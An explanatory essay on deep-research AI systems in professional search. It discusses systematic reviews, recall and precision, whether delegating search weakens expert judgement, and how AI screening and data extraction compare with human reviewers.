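# Expert oversight of automated deep research in professional work, and the risk of reduced user involvement

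## How deep-research systems work and what professional search requires

A deep-research system is an AI system that plans a search, runs it in many steps on its own, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. It is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which uses tools to query search engines and databases and open web pages. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents*, date Google's version to December 2024 and OpenAI's to February 2025. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI advertised reports that draw on hundreds of online sources and take 5 to 30 minutes to produce, for people in fields like finance, science, policy and engineering.

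Physicians, librarians, lawyers and patent examiners used to do such searches themselves, or direct the people who did. Russell-Rose, Chamberlain and Azzopardi point out in *Information Retrieval in the Workplace* that a patent attorney who overlooks one earlier document can expose a client to a lawsuit, and a medical searcher who overlooks a key paper can leave clinical policy resting on incomplete evidence. An expert who signs off on a search therefore has to be able to explain why it is good enough, and it is not obvious that anyone can do so when a machine has done most of the searching.

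### One medical question from request to report

*DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-research system for medicine from the US National Institutes of Health and illustrates it with a question about the earliest imaging features of macular telangiectasia type 2. This disease slowly damages the centre of the retina, and eye specialists follow it with several kinds of scan. The system is a good example because it is tidier than most commercial products, though the commercial ones probably matter more in practice.

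The word "earliest" is ambiguous. It could mean the first change that any scanner can detect, or the first that an ordinary eye clinic would notice. Systems handle this kind of ambiguity differently. In 2025 Huang and colleagues found that most planned straight from the user's prompt, including Grok and Manus, while OpenAI's product asked the user questions first and Google's Gemini drafted a plan for the user to confirm or change. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the current version may ask clarifying questions and now also shows a plan that the user can edit. A misunderstanding wastes more time here than in a chat, because the system may spend half an hour on the wrong question. *IntentRL* (2026) gives this as the reason for training a model to clarify the request before it searches.

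DeepER-Med next plans the search by splitting the question into sub-questions that build on each other: which imaging methods are relevant, what each of them shows, and finally which findings come early. On 500 questions from PubMedQA, a public test set with yes, no or maybe as answers, the system scored 79.2% with sub-questions and 74.4% without. But a plan also limits the search early on. If it leaves out an imaging method, the report will probably leave it out too, and a reader has no particular reason to notice. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes model-written plans as brittle when the question is ambiguous, and warns that an invented step can carry errors into everything after it.

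The system then turns each sub-question into queries. DeepER-Med sends some to literature databases and others to a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked medical facts, and it screens what comes back against criteria that its designers set in advance: relevance to the question, strength of the evidence, quality of the methods. Many other systems work more loosely, in a loop where the model chooses each next query or page from what it has found so far. The name for this is agentic search. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, write one step of the loop as

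$$a_k \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid q, c_k)$$

Here $q$ is the user's question, $c_k$ is what the system has done and gathered by step $k$, and $a_k$ is the next action, which might be to search again, open a source, change the plan or write some text. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model $\pi_\theta$ draws the action from a probability distribution, so each action depends on everything before it and partly on chance. Chen and Bao note that independent runs can produce reports with quite different structure and content even when the underlying knowledge has hardly changed.

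How much a system searches also varies widely. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) logged the queries, retrieved documents and written reasoning of small open models as they answered questions. They gave the same 7,405 questions, based on Wikipedia articles, to two models trained to search by the same method. The model with 3 billion parameters ran about 300 searches in total, while the one with 7 billion ran roughly 18,000 to 22,000, depending on the search engine. Both answered nearly every question, so the smaller model was mostly answering from memory. These models are far smaller than any in a commercial product, and the numbers surely don't carry over. Pezzuti and colleagues left out commercial agents because those agents do not expose the intermediate data.

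A loop of this kind can correct its early mistakes or entrench them. *DEEPMED* (2026) presents a medical agent that typically starts from a tentative answer and then searches to verify or revise it. This process corrected many wrong first answers and made few right ones wrong. That is reassuring for questions with a single correct answer, but less so for literature searches, where queries that start from a first guess are apt to miss studies the guess did not anticipate. Wang and colleagues similarly worry that an early misreading or a sparse first retrieval will persist through later searches and summaries.

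*Analytical Search* (2026) describes the stopping criteria of deep research as implicit, heuristic or user-driven. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) lists premature stopping and uneven coverage among the recurring failures of simple designs, and proposes that the system define before each step what evidence would be sufficient. Users usually have no such definition to consult.

The system then writes its answer as structured prose with links. A long run can gather more text than the model can hold at once, so some systems summarize their earlier steps and work from the summaries, though Huang and colleagues note that this loses detail. DeepER-Med takes its references directly from the source databases so that the model cannot make them up, but a real reference may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research Agents*, want a human to verify that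 it does.

### The decisions that go out of sight

An ordinary search engine returns a ranked list, and the searcher decides which results to open, whether to rephrase the query and when to stop. A chatbot that retrieves once takes over part of this work. It runs a search, gives the top few passages to the model and answers from them. The model often gets only five passages, according to Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*. Because there was only one retrieval, there is little of the search process to reconstruct afterwards.

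A deep-research system may take dozens of steps, each depending on the last. The ophthalmologist who receives the finished report on macular telangiectasia does not see which synonyms the system never searched for, which papers it found but did not open, or which it read and dropped. She also does not see how it weighed two studies that disagree, or why it stopped when it did. Wong and colleagues single out the ranking of sources as opaque, and they think this threatens reproducibility and may hide bias, for instance toward English-language work from Western countries.

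Users can get some of this back. OpenAI lets them restrict the search to named websites, follow the run, interrupt it to change the focus, and read an activity history afterwards. Most of these controls were added after the original product launched. But some professions expect a list of everything the search found and the reason for each rejection, which is different from a history of how the research went.

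### Professional search and the systematic review

Professional search is search done as paid work in a specialist field, where missing or misreading a document has consequences. It usually comes with a brief, a budget and a deadline. Russell-Rose and colleagues cite a list of its requirements: the search must be confidential and current, a colleague must be able to repeat it, outsiders must be able to see why it returned what it did, and it must find everything relevant. The importance of each requirement varies by profession. For example, a lawyer looking for one known case needs far less coverage than a patent examiner.

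The most demanding version, and the best documented, is the systematic review, a study that answers a defined question by finding, selecting and appraising all relevant studies by a documented method. Doctors rely on such reviews, through clinical guidelines, when they choose treatments. The steps are standard:

1. The team writes a protocol, which fixes the question, the sources and the period to search, and has it peer-reviewed before the review itself begins.
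2. A searcher runs a Boolean query in the databases, and the team follows up references in the papers it finds.
3. In screening, reviewers decide which records meet the criteria for inclusion, first from titles and abstracts and then from the full texts.
4. They extract the data they need from each included study, such as who the patients were and how they fared.
5. They appraise each study for bias, meaning anything in its design or reporting that could push the result in one direction.
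6. They synthesise the results, often by a statistical pooling called meta-analysis.

Verberne and colleagues cite estimates that a review takes 67 weeks on average from start to publication, and that 23% of published reviews need updating within two years. This workload helps explain why people want to automate reviews.

A Boolean query combines search terms with AND, OR and NOT. A record either satisfies it or does not, and no ranking comes into it. Here is a shortened and renumbered version of a strategy that Russell-Rose and colleagues reproduce, for studies of acupuncture in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD):

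```
1   Attention Deficit Disorder with Hyperactivity/
2   adhd
3   hyperkin$
4   brain dysfunction
5   OR/1-4
6   Child/
7   child$ or teen$ or youth$
8   OR/6-7
9   acupuncture therapy/ or electroacupuncture/
10  accupunct$
11  OR/9-10
12  5 AND 8 AND 11
```

A slash marks a subject heading, a standard label from a controlled vocabulary such as MeSH, which the medical database MEDLINE uses. A dollar sign stands for any ending, so "child$" also matches "children". Each block lists different names for one idea, and the last line keeps only records that match all three blocks. Lawyers write similar queries, often with operators that require two words to appear within, say, five words of each other.

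Line 10 contains a spelling mistake that is also in the original. "Accupunct$", with a double c, will not match "acupuncture", so the search depends entirely on the subject headings in line 9 and could miss a new article that has no headings yet. Such a mistake is easy to make but also easy to catch, because reviewers have to publish their Boolean queries with the review. A similar mistake at the ninth step of an agent's run would be much harder for an outsider to find.

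Two measures describe how well a search has done. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that it keeps, and precision is the share of the documents it keeps that are relevant. Suppose 40 relevant studies exist, and a broad Boolean query returns 1,000 records, 38 of them relevant. Its recall is 38/40, or 95%, but its precision is 38/1,000, or 3.8%, so somebody has to screen 1,000 records to find the 38. Suppose instead that a deep-research report cites 20 studies, 19 of them relevant. The report looks excellent because its precision is 95%, but its recall is only 19/40, or 47.5%.

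A careful reader can estimate the precision of such a report by looking up the sources it cites. The report doesn't show recall, and outside a worked example nobody knows how many relevant studies exist. Early evidence suggests that high precision with lower recall is a realistic pattern. Wong and colleagues cite a radiology evaluation in which deep-research agents retrieved literature with high precision but only moderate recall. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a similar trade-off in an early test of Boolean queries written by ChatGPT. This may be fine for a quick overview of a topic, but a systematic review that misses half the trials can reach the wrong conclusion about a drug.

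### Who knows the subject and who knows how to search

The ADHD query required both domain expertise and search expertise, and a person may have only one of these. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that physicians once used terms like "hyperkinetic" and "brain dysfunction" for this disorder. Search expertise is knowledge of how to find the subject's literature, which here included subject headings, truncation and the database's syntax.

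Clinicians mostly have subject expertise. In an example from Verberne and colleagues, a general practitioner looking up treatment for an unusual disease can judge the guideline she finds but has no special training in finding every relevant one. Medical librarians have search expertise, and sometimes a good deal of subject expertise too. For the scoping review *Alcohol and Cannabis co-use and HIV risk, Treatment and Prevention Outcomes*, a public health librarian trained in evidence synthesis designed the search strategy from key terms and seed articles, then translated it for each database. Even expert searchers may approach the same question differently. *Patellofemoral Joint Outcomes in Kinematically vs. Mechanically Aligned Total Knee Arthroplasty* merged the results of independent searches by two librarians at separate hospital trusts, who had chosen different combinations of terms.

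Lawyers do much of their own research, and law librarians and paralegals do some of it for them. Specialists handle e-discovery, the search through a party's e-mails and files for evidence in a lawsuit. Patent examiners come closest to combining subject knowledge with search skill, since patent offices train them to understand both the legal claims and the technical content of an application, and their job includes searching for earlier inventions.

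The difference between subject expertise and search expertise matters when a machine does the searching. A clinician reading a deep-research report is well placed to catch a false statement about the retina but would struggle to tell that the search wasn't thorough. The reverse tends to be true for a librarian.

### Professional use in 2026

Scientists and healthcare workers increasingly use OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's Deep Search and OpenEvidence, a medical service, to get answers with evidence attached, according to Wang and colleagues. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also lists Perplexity and Elicit among commercial products, and finds that research agents are converging on one design, in which they plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. OpenAI now lets its system draw on a firm's own document stores and on subscription data services, and lets administrators at companies and universities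 control who may use it. In e-discovery, lawyers were using software to help sort documents for review, known as technology-assisted review, long before these systems existed.

Deep-research systems can produce good results. Wang and colleagues ran DeepER-Med on eight cancer cases that had already been discussed by a hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who agree on treatment for difficult cases. Clinicians judged its conclusion consistent with the board's recommendation in seven cases but were fully satisfied with the evidence in only five, because the system had missed some earlier studies in the other three. So in two cases it reached the board's conclusion from an incomplete search. Clinicians needed to know the cases and the literature to see this, because the conclusion alone would not have shown it. Most users will not have a tumour board's verdict to compare with, so the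 practical question is what a person must still do or examine for the result to count as expert work.

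## What experts contribute to a search and what delegation takes over

Knowing what experts did in a search before automation helps establish what a person must still do. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which professional searchers describe their own work. People don't always search the way they say they do, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate, but the professions differ enough that the broad pattern is probably real.

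### How professionals search

In 2018 Russell-Rose and colleagues published an unusually wide comparison. They surveyed 108 legal researchers, 107 healthcare information professionals (many of them librarians) and 64 recruiters, who search job sites and social networks for candidates. They set the answers beside an earlier survey of 81 patent analysts. The median answers were:

| | Legal | Recruitment | Healthcare | Patent |
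|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per search task | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Queries per task | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Results examined | 21 | 30 | 175 | 100 |
| Minutes per result | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The query counts are not quite comparable, because healthcare and patent searchers build a strategy line by line and count each line, while lawyers and recruiters write one long string and count each new version of it. The number of results examined is a better comparison. Healthcare searchers examine about eight times as many as lawyers, because they value recall and feel obliged to be comprehensive. Lawyers and recruiters care more about precision and tend to stop once they have a good shortlist. Lawyers worry that a court may have overruled a case they find. The number examined also depends on the task. A patent analyst who wants to invalidate a patent may need only one earlier document, which is perhaps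 why patent searchers examine fewer results than healthcare searchers despite taking three times as long.

All four groups rated Boolean logic as the most important feature for writing effective queries. Healthcare and patent searchers gave their lowest rating to relevance ranking, the ordering of results by estimated relevance. Russell-Rose and colleagues suggest that this is because these professions have to show that they searched diligently, and a searcher cannot easily inspect or repeat what a ranking algorithm did. With a Boolean query, the searcher can explain exactly why a record is in the set. Deep-research systems are even more opaque than ranked lists, and vendors are offering them to people who already had doubts about ranking.

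In *Information search in a professional context* (2019), Verberne, He and colleagues asked professionals to each describe one recent search, and analysed the 56 of 71 descriptions that were specific enough. One searcher wanted evidence on rotational atherectomy, a procedure that grinds away hardened plaque, in patients with calcified coronary arteries. The searcher combined terms such as "undilatable lesion" and "rotablation" in Medline, Google Scholar and the hospital trust's own system. The median task involved three sources.

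Surprisingly, only 11 of the 56 respondents clearly searched for themselves, while 22 clearly searched for somebody else. If the library and information specialists among the unclear cases were also searching for others, the second figure rises to 40. People who search for others often cannot judge relevance themselves, and one respondent simply passed the papers on for an expert to sift. These results fit poorly with the idea that subject experts always do the searching in professional search, which Verberne and colleagues still adopt in their 2026 book on domain-specific retrieval. The 2019 sample was small, unrepresentative and dominated by medical tasks, but it suggests that many subject experts had delegated their searching to librarians long before AI came along.

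### Where expert searches go wrong

It is fairer to compare a deep-research system with published human searches, which often contain errors, than with an ideal librarian. *Search Strategy Formulation for Systematic Reviews* (MacFarlane, Russell-Rose and Shokraneh, 2021) collects several audits of published search strategies. A 2006 audit found at least one error in 90% of MEDLINE strategies, and a 2019 audit found errors in 92.7% of strategies for systematic reviews. An audit of reviews from Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in medicine, found a faulty search design in 73%. Some of these errors do no harm, but the Cochrane auditors found errors that limited the accuracy of the search in 53% of cases.

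Most search errors are mundane. A searcher refers to the wrong line number and merges the wrong sets, misses a spelling variant, or types OR where she needed AND. Experienced searchers make these errors too. Russell-Rose and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which a researcher monitored law students' database searches for a year. The students became faster and learned more commands, but they didn't make fewer errors.

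Some of the difficulty of searching comes from differences between databases. According to MacFarlane and colleagues, "NEAR/5" allows up to five words between two terms in Web of Science but four in Embase. A dollar sign stands for at most one character in Embase and for any number in Ovid. A searcher who uses several databases has to translate her strategy into each one's syntax and subject headings. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Evidence Synthesis* (Eastaugh, Still and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which this translation took 5.4 hours on average and up to 75 hours.

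Human searches are also often hard to reproduce. Verberne and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tried to reproduce database searches from published reviews. Only 5% of the searches returned a number of records within 10% of the original.

Still, information specialists, who are librarians or other professionals trained in searching for studies, seem to help. *Searching for studies*, a guide for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews on social policy, cites studies that link their involvement to better searches and better reporting. Yet about 45% of the Campbell reviews examined in *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* mention no information specialist, and only 28% had one as a co-author. Some teams may have had help they didn't report, but for many reviews, the realistic alternative to a deep-research system is probably a subject expert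 searching alone.

### What the expert adds and what the system takes over

A request is usually vaguer than the search needed to answer it, so someone has to turn it into criteria. MacFarlane and colleagues describe the usual procedure for reviews, in which the searcher divides the question into concepts and decides which of them to search for before collecting any terms. A deep-research system takes over most of this work. The user only has to state what she wants at the start and, in some products, approve a plan.

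In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far that opening statement steers the search. They wrote pairs of prompts that described the same task and the same user, except for one fact about the user that ought to affect the answer. Agents worked on each prompt without further input. Other language models, which were not told which version an agent had received, read its search requests and final report and judged which version they fitted. On the resulting scale, 1 means that every pair differed in the expected direction and 0 means no difference on average.

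Across the 110 pairs in the main study, the score was 0.15 for the search requests and 0.83 for the final recommendations. The two scores don't share a calibrated scale, so their ratio doesn't show how much larger the effect on recommendations was, and the judging models produced usable verdicts for only 62.7% of the report pairs. But the pattern looks robust. Among the pairs with usable verdicts, 28 showed no difference in their search requests, and in 27 of those the recommendations still differed in the expected direction. In an earlier exploratory study, agents with different users explored the same broad subquestions in 363 of 390 comparisons, though they often divided their effort differently.

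This should worry professionals somewhat. If a clinician writes that most of her patients are over 80, the report may give sensible advice for that age group and read as if the system had looked for trials in it, even though the system never did. The experiment used general research questions, not systematic reviews, so the inference is tentative, but it suggests that a search may not follow the user's criteria even when they are stated well at the start.

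Experts also know where to look and what words to use. Russell-Rose and colleagues reproduce a patent search strategy that seems to concern rodent poison made unpleasant for people and pets. Whoever wrote it knew a classification code for the subject and knew to search for "aversive" and "nontarget" as well as for denatonium, a very bitter chemical, and its brand name, Bitrex. Eastaugh and colleagues point out that information specialists depend on the rest of the review team for such vocabulary, including rare phrasings and colloquialisms.

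A deep-research system takes over nearly all of this work, within the sources it can reach, and language models are good at suggesting synonyms. Eastaugh and colleagues describe the CORE Information Retrieval Forum, which 131 information specialists attended in January 2025. The attendees left 49 comments about AI, and the use they mentioned most, six times, was exploring search terms and scoping topics. These numbers are tiny and come from people who chose to comment, but they show specialists using AI for vocabulary without handing it the search.

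Russell-Rose, Gooch and Kruschwitz (2021), in *Interactive query expansion for professional search applications*, argue that software should recommend query terms and the searcher should choose among them. Extra terms can harm a query as well as improve it, and a term that suits one part of a search strategy may be wrong in another. In a recruiter's query for Java developers, for example, another word for "engineer" belongs with the job titles and not with the programming skills. Their experiment tested how well software could predict the terms in 74 real strategies, so it doesn't show that searchers choose well.

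Experts also revise the search after reading what it finds. They pick up new terms from the papers, notice that a whole group of studies uses a different name, or realise that they asked the wrong question. This can take more than one session. Verberne and colleagues cite an analysis of a legal search engine's logs in which 55 tasks stretched over 126 half-hour sessions. Agentic search automates this loop, which is probably the largest thing that delegation takes from the expert. The system may revise its queries competently, but the expert misses most of what they would have learned by doing it themselves.

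Someone also has to decide when to stop searching, which people don't do especially well either. MacFarlane and colleagues say that review searchers often find it hard to recognise when they have found enough, and patent attorneys at Bell Laboratories told interviewers much the same in the 1980s. A review team at least has to settle on a search strategy it considers comprehensive and is willing to publish. When a deep-research system runs the search, it also decides when to stop.

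The expert also remains fully responsible for the outcome, even when a system makes most of the decisions in the search. A librarian's reputation depends on her search, and other people may audit it. If a lawyer signs an opinion based on a bad search, her client will hold her responsible.

### The argument that delegation weakens judgement

Many people think this arrangement is unstable, because an expert who takes little part in a search will become unable to judge it. The argument concerns user involvement, the share of the decisions in a search that the user makes or examines. It runs roughly as follows:

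1. A deep-research system makes most of the decisions in a search, so the expert makes and sees fewer of them.
2. Making those decisions is how an expert learns what the literature on a question contains, what terms it uses and where it is thin.
3. She needs this knowledge to judge whether a finished report is complete and fair.
4. Reading the report does not give it to her.

If all of this is true, an expert who delegates a search will judge its result less well than one who did the search herself. The further claim that experts who delegate will gradually lose their general skill from lack of use needs separate evidence.

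Few people dispute that experts make fewer decisions when they delegate a search. Liu, Hoeber and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)*, which covers a workshop at a research conference on how people interact with information. Search systems used to find sources and leave people to evaluate and connect them, but now they increasingly do some of that interpretive work too.

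Searching plausibly teaches experts something, but the evidence is thin. At the workshop, Orland Hoeber argued that in ambiguous or open-ended searches, the value is in what the searcher learns along the way. Chang Liu presented work on "metacognitive laziness", in which people who use generative AI for academic search fail to plan, monitor their progress or adjust their approach. Jaime Arguello described a study of people using a chatbot to learn about osmosis. Some asked it to explain how two concepts differ, or what was important to know, and Arguello suspects they needed to work this out themselves. These people were learners, though, so their situation differs from that of a cardiologist reading about coronary arteries.

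Experts don't strictly need to take part in a search to judge what it found. In an example from the survey of professional search tasks, a consultant asks a librarian for papers on calcified arteries and can still judge them. But unlike the reader of a deep-research report, she can ask which searches the librarian ran and why, and she can read the strategy. Most importantly, she often receives the papers themselves and decides which to use. A deep-research system has already selected the sources and drawn conclusions by the time its user sees anything. The argument for keeping experts involved therefore seems considerably stronger against delegating selection and synthesis than against delegating the queries.

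*Doom Researching* (2026) describes the worry in psychological terms. It distinguishes delegating retrieval from delegating evaluation, and describes a user who still feels in charge but has lost her standard for judging answers. Early in a session, she asks for help because she doesn't feel expert. After many fluent answers, she feels expert enough to accept the next one without questioning it, and she may discover the problem only when she tries to explain the material on her own. The paper is conceptual and does not measure the effect.

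A specialist already has standards of her own, so the description probably fits her poorly in her own subject. It may fit better on search quality, since most clinicians have never had a clear standard for a thorough search. In a somewhat similar case from the workshop report, the librarian Susan Archambault found that after instruction about AI tools, students believed they understood the tools much better, though their actual knowledge had barely improved.

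None of these studies measured whether professional searchers lost expertise. The surveys recorded practices, preferences and needs. The audits counted errors in strategies that people had written without deep-research systems, and the experiment with paired prompts had no human users. Some workshop participants feared that AI would make people worse at writing and critical thinking in the long run. They also called for studies that follow users over time, with control groups and before-and-after tests.

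### The reply that automation frees attention

The main reply is that searching uses up a lot of people's limited attention. *Mind2Web 2*, which presents a test of agentic search, argues that an agent can take over low-level work such as splitting up a query, rephrasing it, browsing and basic analysis, so that people can concentrate on oversight and critical decisions. An agent will also read the two-hundredth page as carefully as the first, whereas people get tired and can hold only so much in mind.

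*Mind2Web 2* (2025) gives some support to the idea that delegating a search frees an expert's time. It contains 130 long web-search tasks, such as choosing several pieces of furniture from IKEA's website within a budget. The best of the ten systems tested, OpenAI's Deep Research, reached 50–70% of human performance in half the time, and beat the human participants on some tasks that required exhaustive searching. Current systems are surely better. But the test measured only the answers and the time taken, not what people did with the time they saved. According to the paper, users also have to rely on an agent's synthesised answers being correct and unbiased, whereas in ordinary search they read the original documents. If an expert leaves that reading to the agent, she has less material to apply her freed attention to.

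A study that Kevin Schott presented at the CHIIR workshop placed AI summaries above the results of a social science search engine. The summaries seemed to reduce mental demand and frustration for some users, who also clicked and rephrased their queries slightly less. The effects were mixed overall, and the study gives only a small hint of how delegation changes a search. Users may have saved effort, but they would probably not have clicked less if they had spent that effort checking sources.

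The reply is strongest for work that teaches the searcher nothing useful. A librarian who spends 75 hours translating a search strategy between databases is likely to make mistakes and does not become a better judge of evidence. MacFarlane and colleagues would gladly delegate this work. Two of their design principles are that software should handle the low-level syntax and that it should show the searcher in real time what each part of her query contributes.

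*Mind2Web 2* counts much more of the search as low-level work, including splitting and rephrasing the query. That is reasonable for someone buying furniture. In a systematic review, however, how the team splits the question into concepts determines which studies it can find, and knowledge of the vocabulary matters most when rephrasing the query. Much of the disagreement about user involvement is about which steps are routine, which depends on the search.

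In 2026, researchers still disagreed about which parts of a search users must do themselves. Verberne and colleagues maintain that, whatever the technology, users still need to formulate queries and select the relevant information. They add that in specialist fields a user must know enough to judge whether a generated answer is correct. These are positions taken in a survey of retrieval methods, not experimental results, and current products can run without the user writing any queries.

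The CHIIR participants mostly wanted people to keep an active role, though they differed on which. Hoeber prefers systems that suggest broader or narrower queries and summarise what the searcher has found so far, and *InterDeepResearch* (2026) also builds user involvement into deep research. Rob Capra was more hopeful about agents, which he thinks could support people more like a human expert does, especially if their developers learn from librarians. Others discussed "friction", the effort a system removes or leaves in place. They wanted to find out which kinds users need in order to learn and which are merely annoying, and they thought the right division of labour would have to be worked out separately for each application.

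## Choosing which steps to delegate

A step is safest to delegate when somebody will notice the errors before they do harm, and the steps of a systematic review differ a lot in this. If software keeps an irrelevant study at screening, whoever extracts the data will probably throw it out, but if it discards a relevant one, nobody is likely to look at that study again. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, so it helps to know which errors the software makes at each step, how much harm they do and whether someone would catch them at a later step.

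### The question and the search

Errors in the review question do the most damage, because every later step applies the criteria in the protocol. If a team defines its patients too narrowly, no later step will reveal the problem, even if the team does everything else perfectly. There seems to be little evidence on how well language models frame review questions. The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), by methodologists from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and other organisations. According to Cochrane, the version released in March 2026 requires a person to verify any question or protocol text that a language model suggests. Vendors can be just as cautious. In slides for the National Academies, the makers of the review software Laser AI leave the criteria, the appraisal of studies and the conclusions to the reviewer, and warn that automation works only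 when the task is well specified.

Later steps also can't recover a study that the search misses. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of language-model agents for whole reviews, and the team's own audits of two runs found incomplete retrieval. The best search figures the paper cites come from TrialMind, a system for clinical evidence. On a test set of 100 published reviews with 2,220 studies, TrialMind's searches reached a recall of 71–83%, against 14–23% for human-written baselines. Even at 83%, a search misses about one study in six. The human-written baselines can't represent the work of good librarians, since the original review teams had found all the studies in the test set.

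The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a librarian's collection of studies on AI search tools, reports a similar weakness in Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Elicit's results were more precise but less sensitive than completed review searches, and they varied when people repeated the same search.

RAISE accepts agentic search for getting an early sense of the literature but not for formal evidence retrieval. This limit is strict because formal retrieval is much of what a deep-research system would do in a review. Translating a finished query from one database to another is a better task to delegate. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, list it among the uses that need human verification, and a librarian can check a translated query line by line much faster than she can write it.

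### Screening and the choice of human baseline

The boldest claims about screening concern otto-SR, a workflow that a team led from the University of Toronto built on commercial language models. The project's page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, shows that the user uploads the citations, so somebody still has to do the search. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then screens the records, and o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model, extracts the data. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, nevertheless presented otto-SR as an end-to-end system that ran from the initial search to the analysis.

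The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* gives the fullest figures. The team tested otto-SR's screening on 32,357 citations from five reviews and compared it with that of graduate-level researchers. They treated the original review authors' decisions after reading the full texts as correct. otto-SR had a sensitivity (recall) of 96.7% and a specificity (the share of irrelevant records it rejected) of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for the human researchers.

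Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. At these rates, otto-SR would keep about 48 of the relevant records (0.967 × 50) and about 104 of the 4,950 irrelevant ones (0.021 × 4,950). The human screeners would keep about 41 relevant records and 94 irrelevant ones. Using otto-SR would be a very good trade, because it would find seven or eight more relevant studies and leave somebody ten more irrelevant ones to discard.

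The size of this advantage depends on who the humans are. In 2020 Gerald Gartlehner, an Austrian specialist in review methods, and his colleagues published a randomised trial of abstract screening. Single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. Here is what each rate would mean for the 50 relevant records:

| Screener | Share missed | Missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 3.3% | 1.7 |
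| Humans in the otto-SR study | 18.3% | 9.2 |
| Single reviewer, 2020 trial | 13% | 6.5 |
| Pair of reviewers, 2020 trial | 3% | 1.5 |

otto-SR looks far better than the people in its own study and about equal to the pairs in the trial. The project page describes the human comparison as a traditional dual workflow, which makes 81.7% surprisingly low.

The two studies measured somewhat different things, which may explain part of the gap. The trial covered only abstracts, while the otto-SR team scored everyone against final decisions on the full texts, and full-text reading gives people another chance to miss a relevant study. The original reviewers may also have applied unwritten rules that the comparison group could not have known. Still, a team with two careful screeners should expect software like this to save time but not to find many more studies, while a team with one screener could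 both save time and find more.

The machine compares more favorably on specificity. Elicit reports that pairs of human reviewers screen abstracts with 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity. In the example above, such pairs would pass about 1,535 irrelevant records to the full-text stage. They probably achieve their high sensitivity partly by keeping anything doubtful, which is sensible but leaves a lot of reading.

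Other screening results are more mixed. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025), one of two Cochrane statements on AI discussed below, cites a review of studies in which AI tools made wrong inclusion decisions 0–29% of the time, with a median of 10%. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three fairly old models on five reviews. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90–100% of the eligible studies and cut the reading by roughly 62–97%. Qwen 2.5 often cut the reading more but found only 77–89% of the eligible studies.

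Losses also accumulate across stages. Llama's recall at the full-text stage was 93–100%, so if its lowest recall at each stage occurred in the same review, only about 84% of the eligible studies would remain after both (0.90 × 0.93). Such rates are hard to measure in small reviews. One of the five reviews had 20 eligible studies, so each missed study lowered recall by five percentage points.

### Extracting data and judging bias

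Extraction errors are easier to catch than missed studies because a reviewer can compare each extracted number with the paper it came from. If nobody does this, a swap between the treatment and control groups can reverse a result, and the meta-analysis will still run without an error message.

The otto-SR team tested extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. otto-SR extracted 93.1% correctly, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. This comparison is more convincing than the one for screening because blinded adjudicators checked the original reviews' data before the team used those data as the standard.

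Whether to delegate data extraction also depends on how often people get it wrong. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites studies suggesting that people make errors, mostly minor, in about 15% of the items they extract. Gartlehner and Nussbaumer-Streit's group puts the figure at up to 50%, depending on the reviewer's experience and the topic. The same group cites error rates of 4–31% for AI tools, with a median of 14%. The median for AI tools is therefore close to the 15% reported for people, and otto-SR's error rate was roughly half of either.

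An error rate alone is a poor measure of harm. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro together on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. It gave all 48 data fields equal weight, so a mistake in a study characteristic counted as much as a mistake in an outcome. But a meta-analysis pools the outcomes, and these can be harder to extract. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) finds that AutoLit, a review platform from Nested Knowledge, still needs substantial human oversight, especially for complex or numerical data.

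Appraising studies for bias takes more judgement. A reviewer has to decide, for example, whether missing patients could have distorted a trial's result. If she is too lenient, a weak trial counts for too much in the conclusions, and no later step routinely repeats the appraisal.

otto-SR did well on this task too, at least on some kinds of study. The team compared its ratings with adjudicated ratings for 345 studies from 12 reviews, using a measure of agreement called Gwet's AC2, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.98 on the standard tool for randomised trials and 0.95 on a tool for observational studies, but only 0.74 on a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. The measure tends to run high when most studies get the same rating, so 0.98 may be a little flattering.

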